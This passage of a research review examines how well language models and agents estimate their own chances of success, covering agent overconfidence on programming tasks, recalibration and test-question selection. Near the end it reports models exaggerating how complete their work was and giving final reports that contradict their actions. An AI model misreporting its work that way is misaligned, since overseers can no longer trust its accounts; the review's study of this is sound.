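Success rates also explain much of what *TRACE* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) found. The method records how uncertain a model is about each token as it writes an answer. It gives extra weight to short bursts of uncertainty, because one wrong digit or name can spoil an otherwise fluent answer. A formula then converts these measurements into a probability. Xu and colleagues fitted the formula either on part of the task being tested or on three other tasks.

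| Test | Brier score, fitted on same task | Brier score, fitted on other tasks | AUROC, fitted on same task | AUROC, fitted on other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multilingual questions | 0.173 | 0.347 | 0.803 | 0.814 |
| Arithmetic | 0.124 | 0.140 | 0.864 | 0.842 |
| Trivia | 0.160 | 0.169 | 0.847 | 0.832 |
| Common misconceptions | 0.091 | 0.212 | 0.654 | 0.659 |

Using a formula fitted on other tasks hardly changed how answers were ranked. On multilingual questions, it ranked them as well as the formula fitted on the task itself, but its Brier score was twice as high, and worse than the score from always stating 50% confidence. On questions about misconceptions, the model got only 86 of 817 right. Stating that success rate as its confidence every time would have given a Brier score of 0.094, far better than the 0.212 from the formula fitted on other tasks.

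Xu and colleagues attribute the loss to differences in how often the model was right. Bayes' rule shows how this can happen. Suppose that right answers receive the same spread of confidence figures on an old task and a new one, and that wrong answers do too. The AUROC is then identical on both tasks. But if the success rate changes from a₁ to a₂, the correct probability for each answer changes as well:

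New odds = old odds × [a₂ / (1 − a₂)] / [a₁ / (1 − a₁)]

If the model's accuracy falls from 50% on the old task to 10% on the new one, answers that should have been given 80% and 50% confidence should now be given 31% and 10%. The model's stated probabilities are all too high, but they still rank its answers as well as before.

In this simple case, someone who knows the success rate on the new task can correct all the probabilities with one number. They could estimate that rate by grading a sample of answers from the task, and Xu and colleagues recommend fitting the formula on such a sample. A hospital or software company with many similar cases can do this, but someone about to start an unusual project usually has no similar cases to grade.

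Rankings of answers by confidence don't always carry over to new tasks either. The model trained by Finlay and colleagues ranked its mathematics answers well, but it ranked its GPQA answers no better than it had before training. P(IK), the 2022 predictor trained on trivia, also ranked some other kinds of question poorly. A change of task can make the cues that confidence is based on less reliable, and correcting for the success rate won't fix the ranking when that happens.

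In experiments by Wu and colleagues, the critic, a network that learns to predict the reward during training, had worse discrimination and calibration on SimpleQA than on mathematics. On 100 very hard mathematics problems, it had an AUROC of 0.881 and a smoothed ECE of 0.061, the lowest of any method they tested. On SimpleQA, its AUROC fell to 0.734, still better than the 0.704 for the model's stated confidence, and its smoothed ECE rose to 0.665.

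A user can decide which answers to check first from a ranking alone. But they need a probability to decide whether to act on an answer without checking it, because that decision depends on how likely the answer is to be wrong.

### From short questions to agent tasks

Nearly all the "unfamiliar" tasks in these studies were short questions with answers that a grader could check immediately. The subject changed from mathematics to trivia or science, but the model still gave one answer and one confidence figure. Kale lists tool use, long-term planning and interactive work among the areas the study did not cover.

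*Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) comes closer to consequential work. It tested formulas that estimate an agent's chance of success from measurements of its whole run. It tested them on GAIA, a set of questions that an agent answers by searching the web and using other tools.

| Where the formula was fitted | Inputs | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge tasks | 48 | 0.255 | 0.273 | 0.620 |
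| Reasoning tasks | 48 | 0.258 | 0.268 | 0.619 |
| GAIA | 48 | 0.169 | 0.265 | 0.620 |
| GAIA | about 5 | 0.142 | 0.233 | 0.686 |

A formula fitted on knowledge tasks ranked GAIA attempts as well as one fitted on GAIA with the same 48 inputs, but its ECE was 50% higher. This repeats the pattern from TRACE on a harder kind of task, though all the rankings were weak. A formula fitted on a mixture of domains had the lowest ECE on GAIA, which suggests that varied training tasks help, as they did with P(IK).

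GAIA questions take many steps to answer, but the final answer is still short and can be checked by software. For longer work, such as writing a program that must pass a set of tests, researchers have mostly asked agents directly whether they will succeed.

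## Agents predicting whether they will complete a task, 2025–2026

When a model rates its answer to a quiz question, the answer already exists. An agent that estimates whether it will fix a fault in a large program has to judge a series of actions it has mostly not taken yet, and many of them will depend on what it finds along the way. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, call this estimate P(IS), for "probability that I succeed", after the P(IK) of Kadavath and colleagues:

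P(IS) = P(an agent built on this model completes the task | the information available so far)

The estimate covers the whole attempt, even when the researcher asks for it halfway through. One reason for defining it this way, given in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026), is that many routes can lead to the same goal, so a given step often has no single correct action, but at the end the task is either done or not.

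Users need an agent's estimate of its chance of success to decide whether to give it the task, whether to stop it or take over during the work, and whether to accept the result afterwards. An agent that used its information well would get better at telling likely successes from likely failures as the work went on.

### Estimates before the work starts

Barkan and colleagues began with 1,140 short Python problems. They showed a model each problem, told it not to start solving yet, warned that failing later would be a very serious mistake, and asked for the probability that it would succeed. The model wrote the program in a separate run. The researchers switched off hidden reasoning in the models that had it, because a model could otherwise have solved the problem before giving its estimate.

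Every model overestimated its success rate, though most ranked the problems better than chance. Within the Claude family, overconfidence fell steadily from the least to the most capable model, and AUROC seemed to rise. The GPT models and Meta's Llama models showed no such trend. The Claude models improved from a worse starting point, and most still had a lower AUROC than several GPT and Llama models.

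Kaddour and colleagues used much longer tasks. They drew 100 at random from SWE-bench Pro, a set of programming tasks in existing software. A solution changes 107 lines in four files on average, and an attempt can take about 15 minutes. One copy of a model attempted each task, and another copy, which could read the code but not run or change it, estimated the chance of success.

Before the work began, GPT-5.2-Codex's average estimate of its chance of success was 70%, but it completed 35% of the tasks. The average estimate was 99% for Gemini 3 Pro, which completed 22%, and 64% for Claude Opus 4.5, which completed 27%. Gemini's Brier score was 0.77, almost exactly what it would have been if every estimate had been 99%.

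Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026), in *Blind Spots*, asked for estimates before command-line work such as configuring systems and processing data. They had each model attempt every task 32 times, so they knew how often it could do a given task, not just whether one attempt had worked. They tested GLM-5.2, a leading open model, and two small models with 9 billion parameters. Adding the reported overconfidence to each success rate gives these approximate averages:

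| Model | Easier set: succeeded | Easier set: predicted | Harder set: succeeded | Harder set: predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 73% | 86% | 62% | 77% |
| Tmax-9B | 55% | 77% | 32% | 56% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 42% | 80% | 22% | 63% |

GLM-5.2 was the least overconfident, by 13 points on the easier set and 15 on the harder one, because it succeeded much more often than the other models. Its predictions were still the highest on both sets. On one task involving a web server's login tokens, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.5-9B both predicted an 88% chance of success, but GLM-5.2 solved it in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none.

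On the easier set, GLM-5.2's Brier score was 0.21, compared with 0.30 to 0.40 for the small models. Predicting its own success rate of 73% for every task would have given GLM-5.2 a slightly better score of at most 0.20. On the harder set, all three models' success rates fell by more than their estimates did, so difficulty may explain part of the overconfidence.

### Estimates during the work

Barkan and colleagues expected agents to judge their chances of success better as they became familiar with a task. They tested ten models from OpenAI and Anthropic on the 499 of SWE-bench Verified's 500 software issues that they could run. The agent could use a tool up to 70 times per issue and rarely needed more. After each use, it estimated the probability that it would resolve the issue. The researchers instructed the agent to prioritize accurate estimates over resolving the issue.

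Most of the models did not improve as expected. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o, the weakest model in the experiment, became much less overconfident. The estimates agents gave after submitting their work separated successes from failures significantly better than their estimates after the first step for only four of the ten models, all from OpenAI. Models that reasoned at length before acting were no less overconfident than the others and no better at distinguishing successes from failures.

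The Sonnet models' AUROC rose at first and then fell below its starting value. Their confidence rose quickly on issues they would resolve, which helped to separate those issues from the rest. But it also rose, more slowly, on the issues they would fail to resolve, and the difference shrank. Several Sonnet models ranked their attempts much better again when they reviewed the submitted work.

In the study by Kaddour and colleagues, confidence moved the other way. A separate copy of the model read the record of the attempt when it was 25%, 50% and 75% complete, and its estimates fell:

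| Model | Succeeded | Average estimate at 25%, 50%, 75% | AUROC at 25%, 50%, 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 67%, 63%, 47% | 0.53, 0.51, 0.53 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 87%, 80%, 67% | 0.49, 0.64, 0.64 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 58%, 37%, 17% | 0.62, 0.52, 0.52 |

Confidence fell during 97% of Claude's attempts and 71% of GPT's. Kaddour and colleagues call this "cold feet". The drop did not help predict failure, because average confidence in successful and failed attempts stayed within five percentage points of each other. Claude's confidence fell slightly more on attempts that succeeded (by 46 points) than on those that failed (by 38). Its average estimate must have equaled the true success rate of 27% at some point between halfway and three-quarters of the way through. Its overconfidence score would then have been zero, even though its estimates barely distinguished the attempts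 that would succeed from those that would fail.

Gemini's AUROC rose from 0.49 to 0.64, so its confidence estimates may have reflected some signs that a task was going badly, but it was still overconfident by 45 points at the last check.

One reason for the opposite trends could be who made the estimate. Barkan and colleagues had the agent judge its own work in progress, while Kaddour and colleagues showed the work to another copy of the model and told it to look for signs of confusion. Models also tend to be more confident in answers presented as their own. But the models and tasks differed too, so the comparison can't establish the cause. Later work, including *Last Step Matters* (2026), has examined step-by-step confidence in more detail.

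### Judging finished work

After an attempt, Kaddour and colleagues showed a fresh copy of the model the task and the finished patch (the code changes), and asked how likely the patch was to be correct. In another version of the prompt, they told the model to look for bugs first. The table gives the average estimate and the AUROC at each stage, with 95% intervals where the paper reports them.

| Estimate | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
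|---|---|---|---|
| Before the work | 70%; 0.62 (0.50–0.75) | 99%; 0.53 | 64%; 0.64 (0.49–0.78) |
| From the finished patch | 73%; 0.58 (0.46–0.70) | 77%; 0.51 | 61%; 0.55 (0.42–0.67) |
| After a search for bugs | 61%; 0.55 (0.42–0.68) | 62%; 0.57 (0.43–0.70) | 47%; 0.64 (0.51–0.76) |
| Actual success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |

Ordinary reviewers overestimated the success rate by 34 to 55 points. Reading the patch also didn't clearly improve their ability to tell good patches from bad ones. For all three models, the estimate made before any work existed had a slightly higher AUROC than the reviewer's, but none of these differences was significant. All three models worked on the same 100 tasks, so their agreement is weaker evidence than three separate experiments would be.

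Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch distracts the reviewer from the difficulty of the task. One task was to add a dark-mode setting to a web browser. Before the work began, the estimated chance of success was 45%, because the agent would need to know the exact name of an option in another company's software. The reviewer saw code that looked sensible and estimated 82%, but the patch failed.

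Asking other models would not have exposed many of these mistakes. Before the work began, the three models agreed about whether the attempt was more likely to succeed or fail on 87% of tasks, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right. When instructed to find bugs, they agreed on only 44% of tasks, and 38% of those shared predictions were right.

A preference for their own work doesn't explain the agents' overconfidence. In a small test on 25 tasks, GPT gave its own patches an average 74% chance of success and Gemini's 51%. But Gemini also rated GPT's patches higher, at 91% compared with 72% for its own. GPT's patches had succeeded more often in the main experiment, so both models may have been responding to quality.

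Models seem to judge finished work more usefully when they compare several attempts at the same task. Suvarna and colleagues had each of their models score 32 attempts by Qwen3.5-9B and pick the best. On the easier tasks, a random pick would have succeeded 42% of the time and a perfect judge's pick 85%. GLM-5.2's picks succeeded on 65% of these tasks and Qwen3.5-9B's own picks on 54%. A model's judgment can therefore help a user choose among many attempts even when its probabilities are far too high, but a user with only one finished patch can't make that comparison.

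### Searching for bugs and recalibrating

Instructing reviewers to look for bugs reduced expected calibration error (ECE) for every model, from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT, from 0.66 to 0.53 for Gemini and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude. One patch that failed was meant to make a library catalogue return an extra identifier. The ordinary reviewer judged the change small and tidy and gave it an 85% chance of success. The reviewer instructed to look for bugs found that another part of the program would still leave the identifier out, and gave it 25%. The search for bugs raised the average cost of a review from $0.23 to $0.52.

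To see whether the reviewers had simply marked everything down, Kaddour and colleagues compared how far the new instructions lowered confidence in good and bad patches:

| Model | Fall on patches that worked | Fall on patches that failed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 11 points | 12 points |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 5 points | 18 points |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 points | 16 points |

Searching for bugs lowered all of GPT's estimates by about the same amount. Gemini and Claude lowered their confidence more on patches that failed than on those that succeeded, as a useful review should, but so few patches succeeded that neither difference was statistically significant.

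If all estimates are too high by a similar amount, a formula can correct them without a second review. Kaddour and colleagues applied Platt scaling to the ordinary GPT reviewer's estimates. It fits two numbers, α and β, to past outcomes:

Corrected confidence = 1 / (1 + exp(−(α + β × original confidence)))

This reduced GPT's ECE from 0.42 to 0.01, but the AUROC stays at 0.58 because the formula keeps the estimates in the same order as long as β is positive. When the original estimates carry so little information, the best correction moves nearly all of them towards the overall success rate of 35%, which makes them similar to those of the forecaster who always says 70%.

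The 0.01 also looks too good to expect on new tasks. A success rate measured on 100 tasks typically differs from the long-run rate by about 0.05 through chance alone, so even an ideal formula would usually do worse than 0.01 on a new sample.

When Kaddour and colleagues took the higher of GPT's estimates from before and after the work, its discrimination was the best of any method (AUROC 0.68), but its calibration was the worst (ECE 0.44). Taking the lower estimate reduced the ECE to 0.32 and the AUROC to 0.57. Without recalibration, every model and method they tried had a worse Brier score than the 0.25 from always answering 50%.

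### When an attempt is worth making

Whether an overconfident estimate does any harm depends on what success and failure are worth. Suppose success brings a gain b and failure a loss c, while declining the task brings nothing. If the probability of success is p, an attempt is worth on average

p × b − (1 − p) × c

Attempting a task has positive expected value when p, the probability of success, is greater than c / (b + c), where b is the gain from success and c is the loss from failure. If the gain and the loss are equal, the agent should attempt the task when p is above 50%. The same rule applies to accepting a finished patch.

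Take an agent that puts its chance of success at 77% and actually succeeds 22% of the time, as Gemini did on average when it reviewed finished patches. With a gain and a loss of 1 each, it expects 0.77 − 0.23 = +0.54 per task and gets 0.22 − 0.78 = −0.56. With other stakes, the results change:

| Loss if the gain is 1 | Attempt if p is above | Agent expects | Attempting really brings | Agent's choice |
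|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9% | +0.75 | +0.14 | Attempts, correctly |
| 1 | 50% | +0.54 | −0.56 | Attempts, wrongly |
| 3 | 75% | +0.08 | −2.12 | Attempts, wrongly |
| 5 | 83% | −0.38 | −3.68 | Declines, correctly |

The agent's overconfidence leads to a wrong choice only when the loss from failure is between about 0.28 and 3.3 times the gain from success. If a failed attempt costs a few cents of computing, trying is worthwhile at either the predicted or the actual success rate. If failure would be disastrous, even an estimate of 77% is too low to justify an attempt.

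Barkan and colleagues tested how models decide whether to take on a task. They offered each model nine contracts in sequence, each to write a short program. A correct program earned $1 and an incorrect one cost $1, but the model could decline any contract. Earlier contracts and their results stayed in the conversation, and the researchers told the model to treat past failures as a sign that it had been overconfident.

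The researchers arranged the contracts so that the model could do half of them. For most models, they drew the feasible contracts from 271 problems that every model had solved, and the others from 193 that every model had failed. They then used all 512 possible orders of feasible and infeasible contracts. A model that accepted everything would break even on average, and so would one that declined everything. In general,

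Average profit per contract = ½ × (share of feasible contracts accepted − share of infeasible contracts accepted)

GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behavior over the nine contracts, and its profit stayed near zero. By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 had become more selective, accepting about half, and its profits had risen. The other Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also earned much more with experience. Claude Opus 4, however, did worse than every Sonnet model, even though it was more capable than some of them.

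Sonnet 3.5 earned more even though its AUROC, which measures how well it ranked contracts, did not improve. It could already partly tell feasible contracts from infeasible ones at the start, but a model that accepts nearly everything makes no use of that ability. A model that uses it to accept 70% of the feasible contracts and only 30% of the infeasible ones earns an average of $0.20 per contract. Several smaller models became worse at ranking contracts as they gained experience.

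Experience changed the models' decisions more than their stated confidence. After eight contracts, every model's average estimate was still above 50%, although it could complete only half the contracts. Barkan and colleagues interpret the difference as risk aversion. For each model, they looked for a cut-off estimate above which it accepted contracts and below which it declined them, allowing the cut-off to vary with the money earned so far. Nearly all the decisions fitted this pattern. A model indifferent between accepting and declining at 70%, for instance, gives losing a dollar 0.7 / 0.3 ≈ 2.3 times as much weight as gaining one.

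The researchers conclude that the models decided roughly rationally, given their estimates, and chose poorly because the estimates were too high. The evidence for rationality is that the models applied their cut-offs consistently. The researchers also tested whether each model preferred more money to less, but the models could hardly have failed this part, because any cut-off between 0% and 100% implies that preference under the equation used.

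The instructions had also told the models to maximize profit, and a model that trusted its estimates would have done that by accepting every contract above 50%. The models required an estimate higher than that, which departed from the instructions but happened to offset their inflated estimates. The reason could be a dislike of losses, as Barkan and colleagues suggest, or the models may have learned to discount their own estimates. If someone recalibrated the estimates, a model that had only been discounting them could stop, but one that dislikes losses would keep declining contracts that were worth taking.

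### Household, shopping and customer-service tasks

Most of this research concerns programming, where software can test the result. Hathidara instead used a simulated online shop and two sets of text-based games, one about household chores. The agent was Qwen2.5 7B, a small model from 2024. At first, its confidence was barely better than chance at predicting success. Hathidara trained it to state its confidence at every step, using a Brier reward that compared each stated confidence with the result of the whole attempt.

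On recorded attempts, training raised the agent's AUROC from 0.52 to 0.68 for the household games, from 0.58 to 0.72 for the other games and from 0.46 to 0.85 for the shop. Some of this improvement came from a simple cue, how far along the attempt was. If failed attempts last longer than successful ones, late steps belong mostly to failures, and an agent can rank steps well by becoming less confident over time. A formula that used only the step number and the length of the agent's output had AUROCs of 0.79, 0.86 and 0.80. After adjustment for these two measurements, the trained agent still scored 0.63, 0.68 and 0.81, well above the untrained one.

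Hathidara also trained the agent while it was playing the household games, which reduced its ECE from 0.42 to below 0.12. Comparing several attempts at each game showed that the agent could recognize from the first step which games it was likely to fail, but was much less able to tell successful attempts at the same game from failed ones. This kind of confidence is more useful for deciding which tasks to hand over than for deciding when to interrupt an attempt that is going wrong.

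In *Agentic Self-Awareness*, Chen, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) altered command-line and retail-service tasks to make them impossible or contradictory, for example by asking an agent to recover eleven records when only five had ever existed. GPT-5.5 identified the obstacle in 54 of 64 impossible command-line tasks (84%). In just 26 of the 64 (41%), it also followed the instructions to abandon the task formally, give the correct reason and not invent a result.

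In the contract experiment, by contrast, models acted consistently on their estimates. They had to give an estimate and a decision together before starting, whereas an agent that discovers an obstacle mid-task has to change its plan without being asked. The two experiments also measured different things, because a model can correctly classify a task as possible and still misjudge its own ability to do it.

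Chen and colleagues then searched for better instructions and control software for GPT-5.5, without retraining it. When they selected only for correct responses to impossible tasks, the score on the command-line tasks used in the search rose from 45% to 94%. In the retail setting, it rose from 42% to 61% on the search tasks but stayed at 25% on new ones, and the share of new possible tasks that the agent completed fell from 59% to 28%. Selecting for completed tasks as well avoided that loss, but the score on new impossible tasks was still only 31%.

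### Newer models

Developers have since replaced most of the models in these experiments. The newest models Barkan and colleagues tested were GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and Kaddour and colleagues used models from the end of 2025. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and described it as the most capable model it had broadly deployed (*GPT-6 Astra System Card*, 2026). Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 in November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). The late-2026 measurements of stated confidence described above come from GLM-5.2 and small open models.

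Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which came out in September, provides some indirect evidence about stronger models. Staff who used Mythos 5.1 for research found that it often exaggerated how complete its work was and failed to check important claims. In biology tests, it produced over-optimistic plans and missed how errors build up over a project's many steps. An agent that misses this will tend to overestimate its chance of finishing a long task.

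Anthropic also measured how often a model's final report clearly contradicted what it had done during training tasks. On a shared set of tasks, the rate was 0.59% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.18% for Mythos 5.1. The check flagged only clear contradictions, so it would have missed milder exaggeration. An agent that reports its work more honestly is also not necessarily better calibrated, because it can accurately describe every change it made to a program and still be wrong about whether the program will work.

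## Difficulty and question selection in tests of models, 2025–2026

The coding agents described above failed most of their tasks and, after finishing, overestimated their success by 34 to 55 percentage points. Psychologists had learned to check such results for how hard the test was and how its writers had chosen the items. Random error can make people look overconfident on a hard test, and misleading items can do so even when people judge their own knowledge well. Researchers have begun to examine both possibilities in models, mostly with quiz questions.

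### Eleven models on easy and hard questions

Michael and colleagues registered their analysis plan before giving eleven models six sets of questions. Developers market five of the models as reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The other six are ordinary chat models. Average confidence was 88% and accuracy 79%. The paper's tables for the separate sets give different averages, about 81% and 72% if every question counts equally, but confidence exceeds accuracy by 9 points either way.

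The gap varied widely between sets. These are the averages across the eleven models:

| Questions | Correct | Mean confidence | Overconfidence score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science trivia, four options | 96% | 91% | −0.05 |
| Reading comprehension | 94% | 82% | −0.12 |
| True-or-false trivia | 82% | 92% | +0.10 |
| Logic puzzles from a law school test | 59% | 84% | +0.25 |
| Age at death (LifeEval) | 53% | 61% | +0.07 |
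| Judging supplied answers, about half of them false | 52% | 69% | +0.17 |

Models were underconfident on the two easiest sets and overconfident on the rest, much like people. The answer format probably added to the underconfidence, because the models had to divide 100% among four options. A model that left 5% on each wrong option could put only 85% on the right one.

The true-or-false questions provide better evidence of a real bias. When people take quizzes, their overconfidence usually disappears once they get more than about 75% right, but ten of the eleven models were overconfident on these questions at an average accuracy of 82%. Errors in the answer key could explain part of this overconfidence.

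Difficulty also depends on the model being tested. Four models got 95% to 97% of the logic puzzles right with average confidence of 94%, which made them underconfident by 2 points. On the same puzzles, the other seven got 37% right on average with confidence of 78%, which made them overconfident by 41 points. These results cover 86 of the original 230 puzzles, because Michael and colleagues kept only those that every model had answered in a usable form.

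### Changing only the difficulty

The six sets differ in subject and format as well as difficulty. Michael and colleagues designed LifeEval, which varies difficulty while keeping the question the same. It gives a model an American's sex and the age they have reached, and asks it to guess their age at death. The model also states the probability that its guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth.

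Official life tables show how likely each guess is to succeed. If the model guesses age k and the allowed error is r years, then

P(success) = Σ S(i) × q(i), for every age i from k − r to k + r

Here S(i) is the chance that the person lives to age i, and q(i) is the chance that someone of that age and sex dies before the next birthday. Lucky guesses can create a hard–easy effect by themselves on ordinary quizzes, but they can't distort this probability because it is calculated rather than based on a count of right answers.

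The effect appeared anyway. From the narrowest range to the widest, average confidence rose 46 points, from 34.2% to 80.5%, while the true probability rose 82 points, from 9.6% to 92.0%. Random error near the bottom of the scale could explain some of the overconfidence at the narrowest range, but it would have to be very large to produce the full gap of 24.6 points.

### Reasoning models and chat models

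The best possible guesses would have succeeded 56.8% of the time on average. Every model scored between 48% and 55%, so the models differed in calibration almost entirely because they differed in confidence.

| LifeEval averages | Reasoning models | Chat models |
|---|---|---|
| True probability of success | 54.2% | 52.8% |
| Mean confidence | 53.5% | 66.5% |
| ECE | 0.037 | 0.150 |
| Correlation of confidence with true probability | 0.94 | 0.48 |
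| Slope of overconfidence against difficulty | 0.17 | 0.73 |

A slope of 0 means confidence follows difficulty closely, and a slope near 1 means confidence hardly changes with difficulty. Claude Haiku 3 had a slope of 0.996 and average confidence of 80%, so it behaved almost exactly like a forecaster who always says 80%.

Memorization complicates the comparison, because the life tables are public. Michael and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 check every response for signs that the model had used specific figures from the tables. It found strong evidence of this in about 71% of responses from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro and in half of those from GPT-o3, but in almost none from two other reasoning models, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4. Those two had slopes of 0.18 and 0.33, well below GPT-4o's 0.60. So memorization doesn't explain the reasoning models' whole advantage, but we can't conclude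 from this experiment that reasoning caused the rest, since the reasoning and non-reasoning models also differ in size and training.

The advantage also did not hold when the models judged supplied answers, about half of which were false. Claude Sonnet 4's average confidence was 96%, compared with 54% for GPT-o3. The prompt presented each answer as one the model had given earlier, which tends to raise confidence.

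### Are models less sensitive to difficulty than people?

Xu, Wen and colleagues (*Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, 2025) tested Llama 3 70B, Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4o on physics, chemistry and biology questions at high school, college and expert level. They concluded that the models' confidence responded less to difficulty than that of the students in Moore and Healy's quiz experiment.

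GPT-4o answered 95% of the high school biology questions and 35% of the expert chemistry questions correctly. If it was overconfident at every confidence level on the chemistry questions, its ECE of 0.485 implies an average confidence of about 84%. Its average confidence on the biology questions was at most about 98%. On that assumption, its confidence was at most about 14 points lower on the chemistry questions, while its accuracy was 60 points lower.

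The students' estimates moved 88% as much as their scores, but this comparison is unfair to the model because the students estimated a total score after a whole quiz. People's confidence in individual answers changes much less with accuracy. In the 1970s experiments, accuracy varied by 49 points and average confidence by only 21, or 43% as much. When Xu and colleagues asked GPT-4o to estimate its total score on ten questions at a time, its estimates moved at most about 54% as much as its accuracy. GPT-4o was therefore less sensitive than people on both measures, though the models and the students answered different questions.

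The model's confidence varied more with difficulty when it didn't have to answer first. Xu and colleagues showed it ten questions, asked how many it could get right, and collected the answers separately. GPT-4o's expected calibration error, averaged over the nine combinations of subject and level, was 0.13 with this method and 0.23 when it answered each question and then stated its confidence. The method also made the models underconfident on some of the easier sets.

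### Questions that models had already failed

Some of the most widely used calibration tests contain questions that models had got wrong. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduced OpenAI's SimpleQA, the set of 4,326 short factual questions mentioned earlier. The question writers saw four answers from OpenAI models to each question and kept the question only if at least one answer was wrong. Most of the answers came from versions of GPT-4. A second person then had to reach the same reference answer independently.

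Xu and colleagues tested GPT-4o on 100 questions from SimpleQA and 100 from Natural Questions, an older set:

| Questions | Correct | Confidence after answering | Estimate without answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 74% | 77% | 75% |
| SimpleQA | 31% | 87% | 25% |

(In the run without answering first, accuracy on SimpleQA was 36%.) After answering, GPT-4o was more confident on the set where it did much worse. The item-selection theory predicts roughly this result for misleading questions. But the last column shows that GPT-4o could tell the SimpleQA questions were hard, so many of them must have been recognizably obscure rather than misleading.

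*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) has a stricter filter. Nearly 1,000 subject experts competed for $500,000 in prizes by writing questions that leading models could not answer. Several models attempted each question before anyone reviewed it. A question with a short written answer went forward only if the models failed it, and a multiple-choice question only if they did worse on average than random guessing. About 13,000 of more than 70,000 submissions passed, and expert reviewers reduced these to a final set of 2,500.

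### How filtering can create overconfidence

Suppose a perfectly calibrated model answers 1,000 questions. It has 90% confidence in its answers to half of them and gets 90% of those right. It has 30% confidence in the rest and gets 30% of those right. A test writer then keeps only the questions the model got wrong, 50 from the first half and 350 from the second. The model's average confidence on these 400 questions is 37.5%.

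The model's result on the new test depends on why it failed these questions the first time. If it repeats every mistake, it gets nothing right and its overconfidence score is +0.375. If its mistakes were pure chance and it answers afresh, it gets 90% of the 50 and 30% of the 350 right, or 37.5% overall, and its overconfidence score is zero. If half of the mistakes repeat, the score is about +0.19. The more mistakes repeat, the more overconfidence filtering creates, even in a model that was perfectly calibrated on the original questions.

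The strictness of the filter also matters. A model with a 90% chance of answering a question correctly each time will make at least one mistake in four independent attempts 34% of the time, so SimpleQA's rule would keep about a third of such questions. Humanity's Last Exam would keep hardly any, because its rule requires all the models to fail.

Testing a model that took no part in the filtering can help show whether question selection makes models look overconfident. If its mistakes are unrelated to those of the filtering models, the selection shouldn't have this effect. The test is only partial because models learn from similar text and may share false beliefs, and questions that are hard for one model are usually hard for others.

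Wei and colleagues also tested the accuracy of Anthropic's Claude models on SimpleQA. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 29% of the questions right, compared with 38% for GPT-4o, so the questions were not hard only for OpenAI's models. Claude declined to answer 35% of them, while GPT-4o declined 1%. Of the questions they attempted, Claude got 44.5% right and GPT-4o 38%.

The 2026 comparison by Wang and colleagues is more informative about calibration. On SimpleQA, GPT-5.4's stated confidence was much worse calibrated than Claude Opus 4.6's, and Mistral Large and Grok 4.20 did even worse than GPT-5.4. Selection might explain GPT-5.4's result if the filter mainly affects OpenAI's models. But it can't fully explain the results for Mistral Large and Grok 4.20, whose developers, like Claude's, had no part in the filtering, unless these models share many of GPT-4's false beliefs.

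### Scores on Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam reports a root-mean-square (RMS) calibration error:

RMS calibration error = √[Σₘ (nₘ / N) × (aₘ − cₘ)²]

The symbols mean the same as in the ECE formula. Squaring gives more weight to large gaps, so the RMS error is never lower than the ECE for the same bins, and the two are not interchangeable. A model that always states 100% confidence has an RMS error equal to its error rate.

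The table combines launch results from Phan and colleagues with late November 2026 figures from Scale Labs' leaderboard for *Humanity's Last Exam*. The last column shows the RMS error each model would have had if it had always stated 100% confidence.

| Model | Correct | RMS error | RMS error if always certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, at launch | 2.7% | 89 | 97 |
| DeepSeek-R1, at launch (text questions only) | 8.5% | 73 | 92 |
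| Kimi K2.5 | 24.4% | 67 | 76 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.2% | 47 | 64 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 44.3% | 38 | 56 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 46.4% | 51 | 54 |
| Second-highest score | 46.5% | 20 | 54 |
| Highest score | 54.8% | 39 | 45 |

Much of the apparent progress in calibration comes from higher accuracy. The top model's RMS calibration error is 39, less than half of GPT-4o's but not far below the 45 it would have scored by claiming certainty on every question.

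Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and the model just above it answered the same questions and got almost the same share right, but one had an RMS error of 51 and the other 20, so difficulty can't explain the difference. Among the models that got between 18% and 22% right, the error ranged from 34 to 72. Some models state much lower confidence than others on questions that are equally hard for them, but a low RMS error doesn't show that a model can tell which of its answers are wrong.

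Phan and colleagues treated high calibration error as a sign of hallucination (confident false statements). *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) counters that a model could get every answer wrong and still have zero calibration error if it stated 0% confidence each time.

Filtering can also raise the share of faulty questions in a test. If the answer key is wrong, a model that gives the right answer is marked wrong, and the question passes the filter. Suppose 3% of the submissions had a wrong key and the models failed all of these. Only about 19% of all submissions passed, so the faulty ones would make up about 16% of those that reached the human reviewers.

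For *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked all 2,500 published questions in Humanity's Last Exam. They accepted 668 unchanged, revised 1,143 and could not settle the other 689. On the corrected test, the accuracy of eight models rose by an average of 7 to 10 points. If the models' confidence stayed the same, their overconfidence would have fallen by as much. But the checkers used models' answers to help find faulty questions, so the revised answer key may favour answers that models tend to give.

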